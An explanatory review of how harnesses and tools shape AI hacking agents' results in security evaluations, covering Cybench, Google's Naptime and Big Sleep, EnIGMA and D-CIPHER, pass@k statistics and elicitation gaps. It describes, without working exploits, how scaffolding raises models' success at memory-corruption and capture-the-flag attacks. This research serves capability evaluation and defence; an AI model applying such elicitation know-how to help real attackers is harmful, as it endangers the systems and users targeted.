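# How tools and interfaces change what AI hacking agents can do, and what security evaluations measure

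## How a language model operates a computer during a security test

An AI hacking agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it operate a computer in order to find or exploit a weakness in another system. Security companies build these agents to probe their clients' defences. AI developers and government institutes run them to learn how much a new model could help an attacker. They test this directly by giving the model a target in a closed environment and seeing how far it gets.

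How far a language model gets in a security test depends on the software connecting it to the computer as well as on the model. A language model takes in and produces text, so something else must act on that text to change anything on a computer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in early systems such as PentestGPT, the model proposed a command, and a human operator typed it in and relayed the result. Software that researchers call the harness, or often the scaffold, has since taken over the operator's job. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

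*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as everything between the model and its environment. This includes the prompts, tools, memory, time limits and rules about which actions need a person's approval, but not the model's trained weights or the target system. The paper cites a programming case in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed six of 50 mobile-app tasks (12%) in the Cursor harness and one (2%) in OpenCode. The sixfold ratio is unreliable because the counts are small and the comparison did not equalise computing effort.

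### One turn of the loop

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 40 hacking puzzles, assembled at Stanford, along with a simple agent. At the start of each turn, the model's context, meaning the text it is given, holds the task instructions and the last three exchanges. The model then writes a response in five parts: a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought about the next step, a log of what it has learned, and a command.

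The harness extracts the command from the model's response and runs it unaltered in a shell, a text interface for running programs with typed commands. The shell runs on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools. The command's output becomes the observation. The harness adds the response and the observation to the context, drops the oldest exchange, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, which was 15 turns in the first experiments.

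With this design, a password that appears in the second turn is gone from the context by the sixth, unless the model has copied it into its log. An agent could fail for this reason even if its model is able to use the password.

A command's output also has to fit within the model's input limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 6,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. Security tools can print far more than that. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports a single command that returned over 30,000 characters of file paths, or roughly 10,000 tokens at that run's average number of characters per token. A harness therefore needs a rule for shortening output, and that rule is part of what researchers now call the agent-computer interface.

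Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" in *SWE-agent*, which describes a system they built at Princeton for repairing software. They borrowed the idea from the study of human-computer interaction, arguing that language-model agents are a new kind of user and that screens and commands designed for people may not suit them. The interface determines which actions a model can take and in what form it sees their results.

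SWE-agent limited how much text the agent saw. If a search found more than 50 matches, it returned none of them and suggested a narrower search. Its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and it shortened all but the last five observations to a single line each. Yang and colleagues tested these rules by ablation, removing one part of the system at a time, on 300 software repairs with GPT-4 Turbo. The full system solved 18.0% of them. Showing the agent more text lowered that rate, to 12.7% when the viewer displayed whole files and to 15.0% when the context kept every old observation in full.

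Those numbers come from a 2024 model, and a newer one may cope better with clutter. But METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in its guidelines for testing autonomous agents that a harness can hide the one line that mattered by trimming too much, or use up the context before the task is done by trimming too little.

### Three levels of action

The interface also determines which actions the model can take. For example, a harmless early step in almost any security test is finding out which machines on a test network are switched on.

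With a raw shell, the model has to know the name of a scanning program, write the range of network addresses in the notation the program expects, and pick suitable options, such as how long to wait for a reply. The shell runs the command exactly as written, so if the model gets an option wrong, the program prints an error and the agent needs another turn to fix it. When the command works, the output is formatted for a human reader, and the model must extract the addresses from it. The advantage of a raw shell is that the model can use any program on the machine, chain several together, or write a new one.

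A tool with named fields handles some of this work. The harness might offer a tool called "find machines", with one field for the address range and another for a time limit. The model fills in the two values, and the harness checks them, assembles the command, runs it and returns a clean list of addresses. The programmer who wrote the tool has already dealt with the syntax, while the model still chooses where to look and what to do with the answer. However, the model is limited to the options the programmer included. If there is no field for scanning slowly, the model cannot scan slowly with this tool.

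With the highest-level interface, the model writes only "scan this network". Code behind the request chooses the program, the settings and the order of steps, and may store the findings for the model to look up later. An interface built from large actions like this is called an abstraction layer. In Singer and colleagues' system, for instance, an ordinary program without a language model can carry out the whole scan. The designers then supply the expertise for the details. If such an agent breaks into a system, that is good evidence that the model can plan an attack, but weaker evidence that it could carry out each step unaided.

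A richer interface may help one model and hurt another. In the Cybench experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested two models with a plain shell and with a pseudoterminal, which keeps a session open so that the agent can work with interactive programs. Counting the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the puzzles with the plain shell and 20% with the pseudoterminal, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. There were only 40 puzzles, so Claude solved one more and GPT-4o three fewer, and the size of either effect is very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pseudoterminal gave the models more freedom but also added complexity, which only Claude handled well.

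Later coding agents differ in the tools they give the model. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reviews their harnesses and describes several with specialised commands for searching and editing, as well as mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a general-purpose shell.

### Four kinds of test

Hacking agents face four main kinds of test, and a harness that suits one may be of little use in another.

In the narrowest kind of task, the agent receives a program's source code and must find a flaw, often proving it by producing an input that makes the program misbehave. Google's Project Naptime worked on such tasks. CyberGym, a large collection listed by He and colleagues, draws on 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software.

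A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle that ends in finding a secret string called the flag. In one Cybench task, the agent gets the source code of a website that leaks a username and password. The site also asks for a one-time code, but the check for that code has a bug. The agent must spot both mistakes and combine them to get in and read the flag. Scoring is easy because the agent either has the flag or does not. Human teams have long competed in CTFs, so their times can be used to measure difficulty. The fastest team's time ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours across the Cybench puzzles.

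CTF solutions circulate on the internet and end up in training data, which weakens CTFs as tests. He et al. report that the makers of one benchmark, CTFusion, detected 71 cases of memorisation. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) partly address this by planting a new random flag before each run. This prevents a model from succeeding by recalling a flag, but it could still use a memorised method.

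Most CTFs test one skill on one machine. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must break into one machine and then move on to others, as an intruder in a company would. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of such ranges, with realistic web applications and internal networks modelled on those of businesses. The agent has to keep track of more in a range than in a CTF, because a credential from one machine may only become useful an hour later on another. This makes the memory rules described above more important.

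The last kind of test is the live penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a real organisation's systems to find their weaknesses. He et al. divide a full test into reconnaissance, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploitation, gaining higher privileges, moving sideways through the network, and reporting. Real systems have users, defenders and rules about what is off limits. They also have no flag, so somebody has to check whether each reported weakness is genuine. Live tests are the most realistic kind and the hardest to repeat, because the network will have changed by the time a second agent tries it.

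### Counting attempts: pass@k

Language models choose their words with some randomness, so the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of failing all k times is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

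1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. According to *CT0* (2026), OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 series give CTF scores as pass@12, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts, based on 16 runs per task.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and it goes wrong when p is an average over a whole benchmark. Dhakal and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5, twice on 104 web-hacking challenges, and it solved 70 each time. With p = 70/104 and k = 2, the formula predicts that about 93 challenges would be solved at least once, but the actual number was 81. Codex solved 59 challenges in both runs and 23 in neither, because some were easy for it and others close to hopeless, and a second attempt rarely changes the result for either kind.

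Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that there is a bias even within a single task if p is only an estimate from a few runs. Their remedy is to make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. By this method a single success in 16 runs gives a pass@12 of 75% for that task, against a pass@1 of about 6%. At the other end, no successes gives a score of zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against reading that as an impossibility. An agent with a true 10% chance would fail all 16 runs nearly one time in five.

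Whether pass@12 exaggerates the danger depends on the attacker's situation. Someone working on a stolen copy of a program can fail eleven times and lose only computing time, but on a live network each failure gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

Besides the number of attempts, a test's budget limits turns and tokens. The original Cybench runs allowed 15 turns with 6,000 tokens of input. *BountyBench* (2025), which reused the same loop on real software, allowed 50 calls to the model and 8,192 tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that several government AI safety institutes jointly ran the Cybench tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts at each task. Comparing Cybench percentages from such different set-ups gives little evidence of which model is the better hacker.

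### Elicitation

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques, none of which retrains the model: writing better prompts, providing tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several attempts, building a more elaborate harness, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

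The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test set-up and the score it could reach with better tools, prompts or budget. Evaluators can measure only the first score. They can show that a gap existed by building a better harness that raises the score, but they cannot show that no gap remains. METR instead asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. It also separates failures that have a quick general fix, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, from failures that may reflect a real limit of the model. Evaluators should fix the first kind before they count the score.

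Closing the gap can conflict with comparing models fairly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) bases the choice between these goals on the purpose of the test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten governmental members include the United States and the European Union. Identical prompts and settings make sense for some comparisons, but a prompt or harness that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one.

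## Project Naptime: an old benchmark rerun with better tools

A well-documented early case of an elicitation gap dates from June 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reran part of a hacking benchmark that Meta had published two months earlier. They used their own harness, called Naptime. On one group of tasks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and they announced an improvement of "up to 20x".

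That figure combines the effects of several changes. Besides giving the model tools, Glazunov and Brand allowed it more attempts, and on another group of tasks they changed how the test detected a success. They published enough scores to separate most of these effects. The tools mattered a great deal for some models and tasks, and hardly at all for others.

### Meta's one-answer format

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's suite of security tests for language models. Glazunov and Brand reran the part in which a model must exploit memory flaws in short C and C++ programs. Much of the suite measures other risks, such as whether a user can trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

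A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data such as a user's input. C programs do not automatically check that the data fits. If the input is too long, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer, so a person who controls the input can change values they should not be able to. In the example Bhatt and colleagues give, the neighbouring value is an integer that starts at 11. An input that changes the integer at all earns half a mark, and one that sets it within a particular range of 22 values earns a full mark.

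A harder group of tasks, which Glazunov and Brand call "advanced memory corruption", covers a wider range of flaws, including integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. In these tasks, the model has to make the program crash and gets no partial credit.

Bhatt and colleagues generated most of these programs at random so that the programs could not have appeared in a model's training data. For each random program, they also generated an input that triggers the flaw, which guarantees that a solution exists.

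The weak point was the answer format. The model received a whole source file and had to reply in JSON, a text format that software can read easily, with one field for the input that would exploit the program and no room for reasoning. To answer correctly, it had to trace how the program reads its input, work out the layout of memory, count bytes and convert numbers into their binary form, all before writing the first character. It could not run the program to test its answer.

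Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

This format is inexpensive to run, treats every model alike, and lets a program score the answers. Bhatt and colleagues also meant the benchmark to work with any kind of system, which is why Project Zero could test an agent on it. But they drew a conclusion about what models could do in general after measuring only what models could do without writing out intermediate reasoning.

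### Naptime's principles and tools

Glazunov and Brand proposed five principles for testing models on this kind of work. A model should have space to reason in writing, because in their experience longer explanations consistently led to more accurate results. It should work in an interactive environment, where it can try an input, see what happens and correct a near miss. It should have specialised tools like those of a human researcher, but not tools so powerful or awkward that they overwhelm it. The test should check solutions automatically and with certainty. Finally, evaluators should start several independent runs so that each can follow a different theory about the flaw, because Glazunov and Brand found it very inefficient to have a model consider several theories within one run.

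Automatic checking also makes repeated runs useful. If a checking program can confirm a crash, it can pick the one good run out of 20 without a person reading the other 19. This works only for flaws that make software fail visibly. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules but keeps running, rarely cause visible failures. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

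Naptime gives the agent four tools:

- The code browser returns the source code of a function, variable or class that the agent names, and lists the places where the program uses it. If a name matches several items, the tool returns the list so that the agent can choose one. This is more than a short test program needs, but Glazunov and Brand built it with large codebases in mind.
- The Python tool runs scripts in a closed environment. The agent uses it for arithmetic and for building inputs that have to be exact to the byte.
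- The debugger runs the target program on an input. It can pause the program at a chosen line and show the values in memory there, and it reports any crash.
- The reporter lets the agent declare that it has finished or give up.

When the agent reports success, a separate program called the controller checks whether the crash happens, so the agent cannot score by describing a flaw convincingly. Each run in the main experiments could last up to 16 steps.

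Glazunov and Brand published one complete run by GPT-4 alongside its answer to the same task in Meta's format. The target program expects a number, then a length, then a string of that length. It copies the string into a buffer without checking the size. In Meta's format, GPT-4 answered with a plain string of letters. The program would have read four of those letters as an enormous length and stopped with an error.

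With Naptime, the model looked up the relevant functions one by one, found the unchecked copy and wrote a short script to build an input. That input repeated the earlier mistake of leaving out the first number, so the program again read letters as the length. This time the debugger returned the error message. The model identified what was missing, and its second input crashed the program. The run took ten tool calls.

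### Buffer overflows

The "20x" comes from dividing 1.00 by 0.05. The 1.00 is Naptime's score when GPT-4 Turbo had 20 attempts at each task, although it had already reached 1.00 with ten. The 0.05 is Meta's average for single answers. For a like-for-like comparison, Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt with one, ten and 20 attempts, and reported all the results as pass@k.

| Model | Meta's format, 1 attempt | Meta's format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
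|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo started with a score of 0.02. Allowing 20 attempts without Naptime added 0.18, and using Naptime without extra attempts added 0.69. Doing both added 0.98, which is 0.11 more than the sum of the separate gains. Naptime's tools and working conditions account for 70% to 82% of the total gain, depending on how that 0.11 is divided, and repeated attempts account for the rest.

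Ratios are a poor way to express this improvement. On the same figures, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime was about 35 times as high at one attempt and five times as high at 20. The larger ratio depends on a baseline of 0.02, which a few lucky answers could have doubled.

According to Glazunov and Brand, every success they recorded in Meta's format was partial. An input could earn half a mark just by having a length within a certain four-byte range. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 therefore means that it earned half marks on about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none, whereas with Naptime it solved all of them. The GPT models outscored the Gemini models in Meta's format because their answers varied more between attempts, so they hit the right length more often. That is closer to luck than skill, and Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off around 0.50 no matter how many attempts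 they allowed.

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, repeated attempts alone raised the score by 0.01 and Naptime alone raised it by 0.39, but the two together raised it by 0.98. More than half of that improvement required both. This makes sense, since 20 tries help much more when each has a fair chance of success than when each is nearly hopeless.

An attempt with Naptime also includes more work than an attempt in Meta's format. During one run the agent can test an input, see it fail and build another, as GPT-4 did in the published example. It may be fairer to compare 20 single answers with one Naptime run of at most 16 steps, since the number of model responses is then similar. GPT-4 Turbo still scores much higher with Naptime on that comparison, 0.71 against 0.20, though each step takes more compute because the model has to read the growing record of the run.

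It is unclear which part of Naptime produced these results, because no ablation let the model reason in writing without a debugger, or use a debugger without Python. Some of the 0.69 may have come from letting the model think before it answered.

### Smaller models and one extra sentence

Naptime barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on these tasks. With 20 attempts, the model scored 0.21, compared with 0.19 in Meta's format. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, rose from 0.01 to 0.26.

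One of Glazunov and Brand's two explanations is that a model has to be good enough to use the tools. In a single run it must request the right source code, write valid Python, run the target and report the result, and smaller models often fail at one of these steps. GPT-4o may have had similar trouble with the pseudoterminal in the Cybench experiments. A simpler environment would probably suit smaller models better, but Glazunov and Brand kept the flexible one because they expected real software to require it.

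The other explanation is the prompt. Meta did not mention in its original instructions that the task involved exploiting a memory flaw, and at first neither did Glazunov and Brand. The program cannot produce the winning score in normal use, so a model that takes the task at face value may spend its run looking for a legitimate input that does not exist. When they read through the runs, they saw that the omission was holding the smaller models back, so they added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 0.72 at 20 attempts, up from 0.26.

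For this model, one sentence stating the goal raised the score more than all the tools, which had added only 0.25. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit similarly but reported no test of this. They also reported no test of the sentence in Meta's format, so its effect without tools is unknown. Still, an attacker would tell the model the goal, so a test that leaves the goal out will underestimate the danger from models that are poor at guessing it.

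Glazunov and Brand chose four models with a proven ability to use tools, and they left out the Mistral models because they could not get the multi-step agent to work reliably with Mistral's software interface. So the average gain across all the models in Meta's study could well have been smaller.

### Advanced memory corruption

On the harder tasks, Glazunov and Brand reported a new top score of 0.76, achieved by GPT-4 Turbo. The same model had scored 0.16 in Meta's study, where the best result was another model's 0.24.

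Part of Naptime's improvement came from a change to the test programs rather than to the agent. A program that writes outside its buffer may damage only unused memory and finish normally, which Meta's test recorded as a failure. Glazunov and Brand rebuilt the programs with AddressSanitizer, a standard testing tool that checks every memory access and stops the program at the first illegal one. With the same prompt and one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32.

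AddressSanitizer made success easier to achieve as well as easier to detect. In the published run, the program's own test for success required the overflow to place a particular value in a neighbouring buffer. The agent's string was too short to reach that buffer, but it ran past the end of the first one, so AddressSanitizer stopped the program and the run counted as a success. In Meta's original environment, the same input would probably have scored zero. The looser standard is reasonable for finding flaws, because an illegal write proves that a flaw exists. Meeting that standard is weaker evidence that a model could turn the flaw into a working attack.

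With AddressSanitizer in place, Naptime made little difference when models had a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in the one-answer format and 0.36 with Naptime, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo much more at 20 attempts, raising its score from 0.42 to 0.76.

Then Glazunov and Brand found a problem with the tasks. Some of the generated programs contained a character-decoding function that deliberately halted the program on unexpected characters. A model could cause a crash by supplying one, without triggering the memory flaw. They removed the check and reran everything. All scores in the next table come from the corrected tasks with AddressSanitizer enabled.

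| Model | One-answer format, 1 attempt | One-answer format, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The best score fell from 0.76 to 0.58, and the top model was now Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by 0.21 with Naptime at 20 attempts but by only 0.10 in the one-answer format, so the shortcut had exaggerated the tools' benefit.

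With one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22 with the tools and 0.27 without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not benefit from the tools either. Glazunov and Brand give no margins of error, and gaps of three or five points could be chance. Apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score doubled, these results show no sign of the large gains seen on the buffer overflows.

GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score was 0.12 in the one-answer format without AddressSanitizer. Better crash detection with AddressSanitizer raised it to 0.26. From there, Naptime alone added 0.06, and so did allowing 20 attempts without Naptime. Using both raised the score to 0.55, which is 0.17 more than the two separate gains would produce if added together.

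One likely reason is that repeated single answers resemble one another. In the one-answer format, three of the four models did no better with 20 attempts than with ten. Each Naptime run can try a different approach and test it, which is why Glazunov and Brand recommended independent runs.

Even so, many of the tasks were too hard for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the same 22% chance per run on every corrected task, it would have solved about 92% of them in ten runs. It solved 51%, because the tasks varied widely in difficulty, as they did for Codex on the web-hacking challenges.

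Allowing more steps raised scores further. On the original, uncorrected tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 runs of 16 steps, 0.68 with 40 runs of 16 steps, and 0.76 with 20 runs of 32 steps. Both changes doubled the total number of steps allowed, so on this evidence longer runs were the better use of the extra steps. Glazunov and Brand had not searched thoroughly for the best settings, so even their improved scores were not an upper limit.

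### The limits of the result

Glazunov and Brand described the research that the models could now do as "admittedly rather basic". They thought substantial progress was still needed before such tools would make a difference to security researchers' daily work.

Their main reservation was about the benchmark. Its programs are short and always contain a flaw, which the agent always reaches by supplying an input. In real software, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding which parts of a large system an attacker can influence. They compared solving the benchmark to fuzzing, a standard method in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and waits for a crash. An expert often aims a fuzzer at one suspicious piece of code, and solving an isolated challenge is more like that one step than the expert's whole job.

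So Project Zero and Meta mostly agreed about how dangerous the models of 2024 were in practice, but disagreed about whether Meta's test could have detected a dangerous model. Glazunov and Brand argued that if an expert would need several rounds of guessing and checking, a test has to allow the model the same, or evaluators may overlook a breakthrough. The buffer overflow scores strongly support their argument. GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 0.05 in Meta's test, although it could solve every one of those tasks.

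### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Naptime soon became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In October 2024 the team reported a flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into a great many other programs. Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the flaw reached an official release.

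The team had made the search easier by giving the agent a starting point. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent the description and text of a change. They asked it to look for related problems that the developers had not fixed. Human researchers often work this way because similar bugs tend to occur near each other. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a flaw only loosely connected to the change it had started from.

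The interactive environment was important here too. The agent first tried to adapt a test that came with the code change, but the test needed an extension that was missing from its copy of SQLite. After reading the error message, the agent searched the code for a built-in alternative. Its theory of the bug was vague until the program crashed, and then it gave a precise explanation. The crash came from a debugging check that release versions of SQLite leave out. Without that check, the bad write would have corrupted memory.

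Project Zero also asked why fuzzing had missed the flaw. The usual fuzzing set-ups either left out the relevant extension or used an older version of the code. The team then ran a general-purpose fuzzer on the right version for 150 hours of processor time, and it found nothing. They admitted that this fuzzer works poorly on database queries, because most randomly generated queries are invalid. They thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep.

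In July 2025, Google's president of global affairs wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google's threat intelligence staff had supplied information that led the agent to it. Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real attack. It is hard to tell how much the agent contributed, because Google refused to give details of how it had stopped the attack, as SecurityWeek reported in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

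The following month, Google published a list of 20 more flaws. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that their possible impact ranged from low to high and that they affected the Redis database, among other programs. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* also named FFmpeg, which processes video, and ImageMagick, which converts images. Google withheld the technical details until the developers had time to fix the flaws, so outsiders could not yet judge how hard the flaws had been to find.

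By 2026 Big Sleep was part of the routine development of Google's Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Big Sleep and CodeMender, another of the company's AI security tools, check all changes to the code every 24 hours. In May 2026 the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. The Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive versions of the browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Big Sleep did not find all of these bugs. By then the team had also built a newer harness around Gemini, in which a second agent criticises the first one's findings, and outside researchers were sending in far more reports than before.

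The clearest measure of Big Sleep's progress is a comparison with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built specifically for JavaScript engines and the kind of specialised fuzzer that the team had rated highly in 2024. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted the bugs that each found between April and September 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

The result depends on what one counts. Big Sleep filed 441 reports to Fuzzilli's 316, but many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Among reports that the bug tracker classed as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95, but many of these were duplicates or needed no action. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that led to at least one fix and were neither duplicates nor intended behaviour. By that measure, Big Sleep found 45 and Fuzzilli 37, which Groß calls roughly a tie.

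The two systems mostly found different bugs. Only 25% of the specific vulnerabilities overlapped, though Groß thinks that figure is probably too low. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. Groß recommends that software makers use both methods. The study does not compare what each bug cost to find, because nobody had yet tuned either system for cost.

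## Debuggers, server connections and typed tools for capture-the-flag agents

Naptime's debugger handled one request at a time, whereas people who play capture-the-flag contests keep a debugger open over many steps. They pause a program, look at a value in memory, and use it to decide where to look next. They work with a challenge server in the same way, sending a line and reading the reply before choosing the next line. An agent with an ordinary shell tool often cannot do this, so since 2024 several teams have built interfaces that aim to make it possible. It is harder to establish how much those interfaces help.

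### Programs that wait for input

The simplest harness returns a program's output only when the program has finished. This works for a program that does one job and stops, but a debugger prints a prompt and waits for input. A server connection does much the same.

The simple harness cannot type a reply to a program that is waiting for input. Either the harness kills the program after a time limit, or the program finds no input and exits. The agent's next command then goes to the shell instead of the program.

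*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash opened radare2, an interactive program for reverse-engineering software, and then sent radare2's own commands as its next actions. A person at a keyboard would type them in that order, but here they went to the shell, which does not recognize them. GPT-4 Turbo made similar mistakes.

An agent can get around the problem by writing a script that contains every debugger command or server message in advance. This works if it already knows what to send. Otherwise, it has to run the script, read the result, add a line and start again from the beginning. Some servers also pick new random values for each connection, so a value from one run may be useless in the next. The script can also fail. In one of Udeshi and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote a Python script to control a debugger, but the machine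 lacked some utilities the script needed, and several attempts to fix this failed.

### EnIGMA's persistent sessions

With a persistent session, the harness starts the debugger or connection once and keeps it running between turns. Each action sends a line to the running program, and the harness returns what the program prints. The best-known system of this kind is EnIGMA, which Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues built in 2024. The description of EnIGMA here is second-hand, drawn from later papers that extended it or compared other systems with it.

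*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the agent's commands. Six control the debugger: start a session, set a point where the program pauses, continue, step forward by a number of instructions, pass any other command to the debugger, and stop. Four control a server connection in a similar way. The "any other command" option avoids the usual limits of tools with named fields.

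EnIGMA also has commands for turning a compiled program back into readable code, and keeps SWE-agent's commands for viewing and editing files. A second language model summarises long outputs before the main agent reads them.

A model may not use these tools even when it has them. Zhuo and colleagues, who used an extended version called EnIGMA+ to collect successful runs for training smaller models, warn that nothing guarantees regular use of the special commands. A model may prefer the ordinary shell, which is still available. An EnIGMA score therefore shows how a model performed with a debugger available, and only a count of debugger calls would show how much the debugger contributed.

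### EnIGMA, D-CIPHER and a plain agent

Several of EnIGMA's developers later built D-CIPHER, which divides the work among three kinds of agent instead of using interactive tools. An auto-prompter explores the challenge for up to five turns and writes a starting prompt. A planner reads that prompt and breaks the job into tasks. For each task, a new executor starts with an empty history, runs commands and sends back a summary. The planner reads these summaries instead of the executors' raw output, which keeps its context short.

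Udeshi and colleagues compared D-CIPHER with EnIGMA and with an older, plain agent from New York University (NYU) on three sets of challenges. NYU CTF Bench has 200 university-level challenges from CSAW, a student competition. The HackTheBox set has 50 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (analyzing compiled programs).

| Harness, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | HackTheBox |
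|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NYU agent | 13.0% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| EnIGMA | 13.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 22.5% | 44.0% |
| D-CIPHER without the auto-prompter | 22.0% | 20.0% | 44.0% |

All four rows list the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they probably don't all use the same version. Udeshi and colleagues ran D-CIPHER on the version dated 22 October 2024. They copied EnIGMA's scores from the EnIGMA paper, which first appeared in September 2024. Unless EnIGMA's builders reran everything later, their agent used an older version.

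The HackTheBox results suggest that the model version matters. Udeshi and colleagues reran the plain agent with recent models, and it beat EnIGMA by 12 points there. EnIGMA's debugger and file commands are unlikely to have made it that much worse, so the newer model is the likelier explanation. The newer model may also account for some of D-CIPHER's 5.5-point lead on NYU CTF Bench. Zhuo and colleagues later ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in EnIGMA+, and it solved 16.7% of the 192 NYU challenges they could set up, which closes about half the gap. But they had also changed the summariser and replaced EnIGMA's spending limit with a 40-turn limit, so this comparison does not isolate the model's effect either.

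D-CIPHER solved 12 more of the 200 challenges than the plain agent, and this improvement is easier to interpret because the same team ran both. When Udeshi and colleagues removed the planner and left a single executor to do everything, D-CIPHER's score dropped to 14.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from dividing up the work.

Interactive tools should help most with binary exploitation, in which the agent attacks a running program by feeding it carefully chosen input. EnIGMA scored 18.0% in this category and D-CIPHER 12.8%, but there were fewer than 40 challenges, so the gap is only about two challenges. D-CIPHER had no interactive tools, yet it scored 28.2% in the same category when run without its auto-prompter.

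Udeshi and colleagues also read the logs of two challenges on which the systems differed. EnIGMA solved the first, a cryptography problem, with GPT-4o, which Udeshi and colleagues attribute to its commands for reading and editing long files. D-CIPHER's executors kept filling their contexts by printing large files, and each new executor had to examine the same files again. The second challenge was to get past the password check in a compiled program, a task suited to a debugger. D-CIPHER solved it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by studying both the code and the running program. EnIGMA submitted guesses and never made good use of its tools, which is roughly what Zhuo and colleagues' warning would lead one to expect.

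### Plain prompting on high-school challenges

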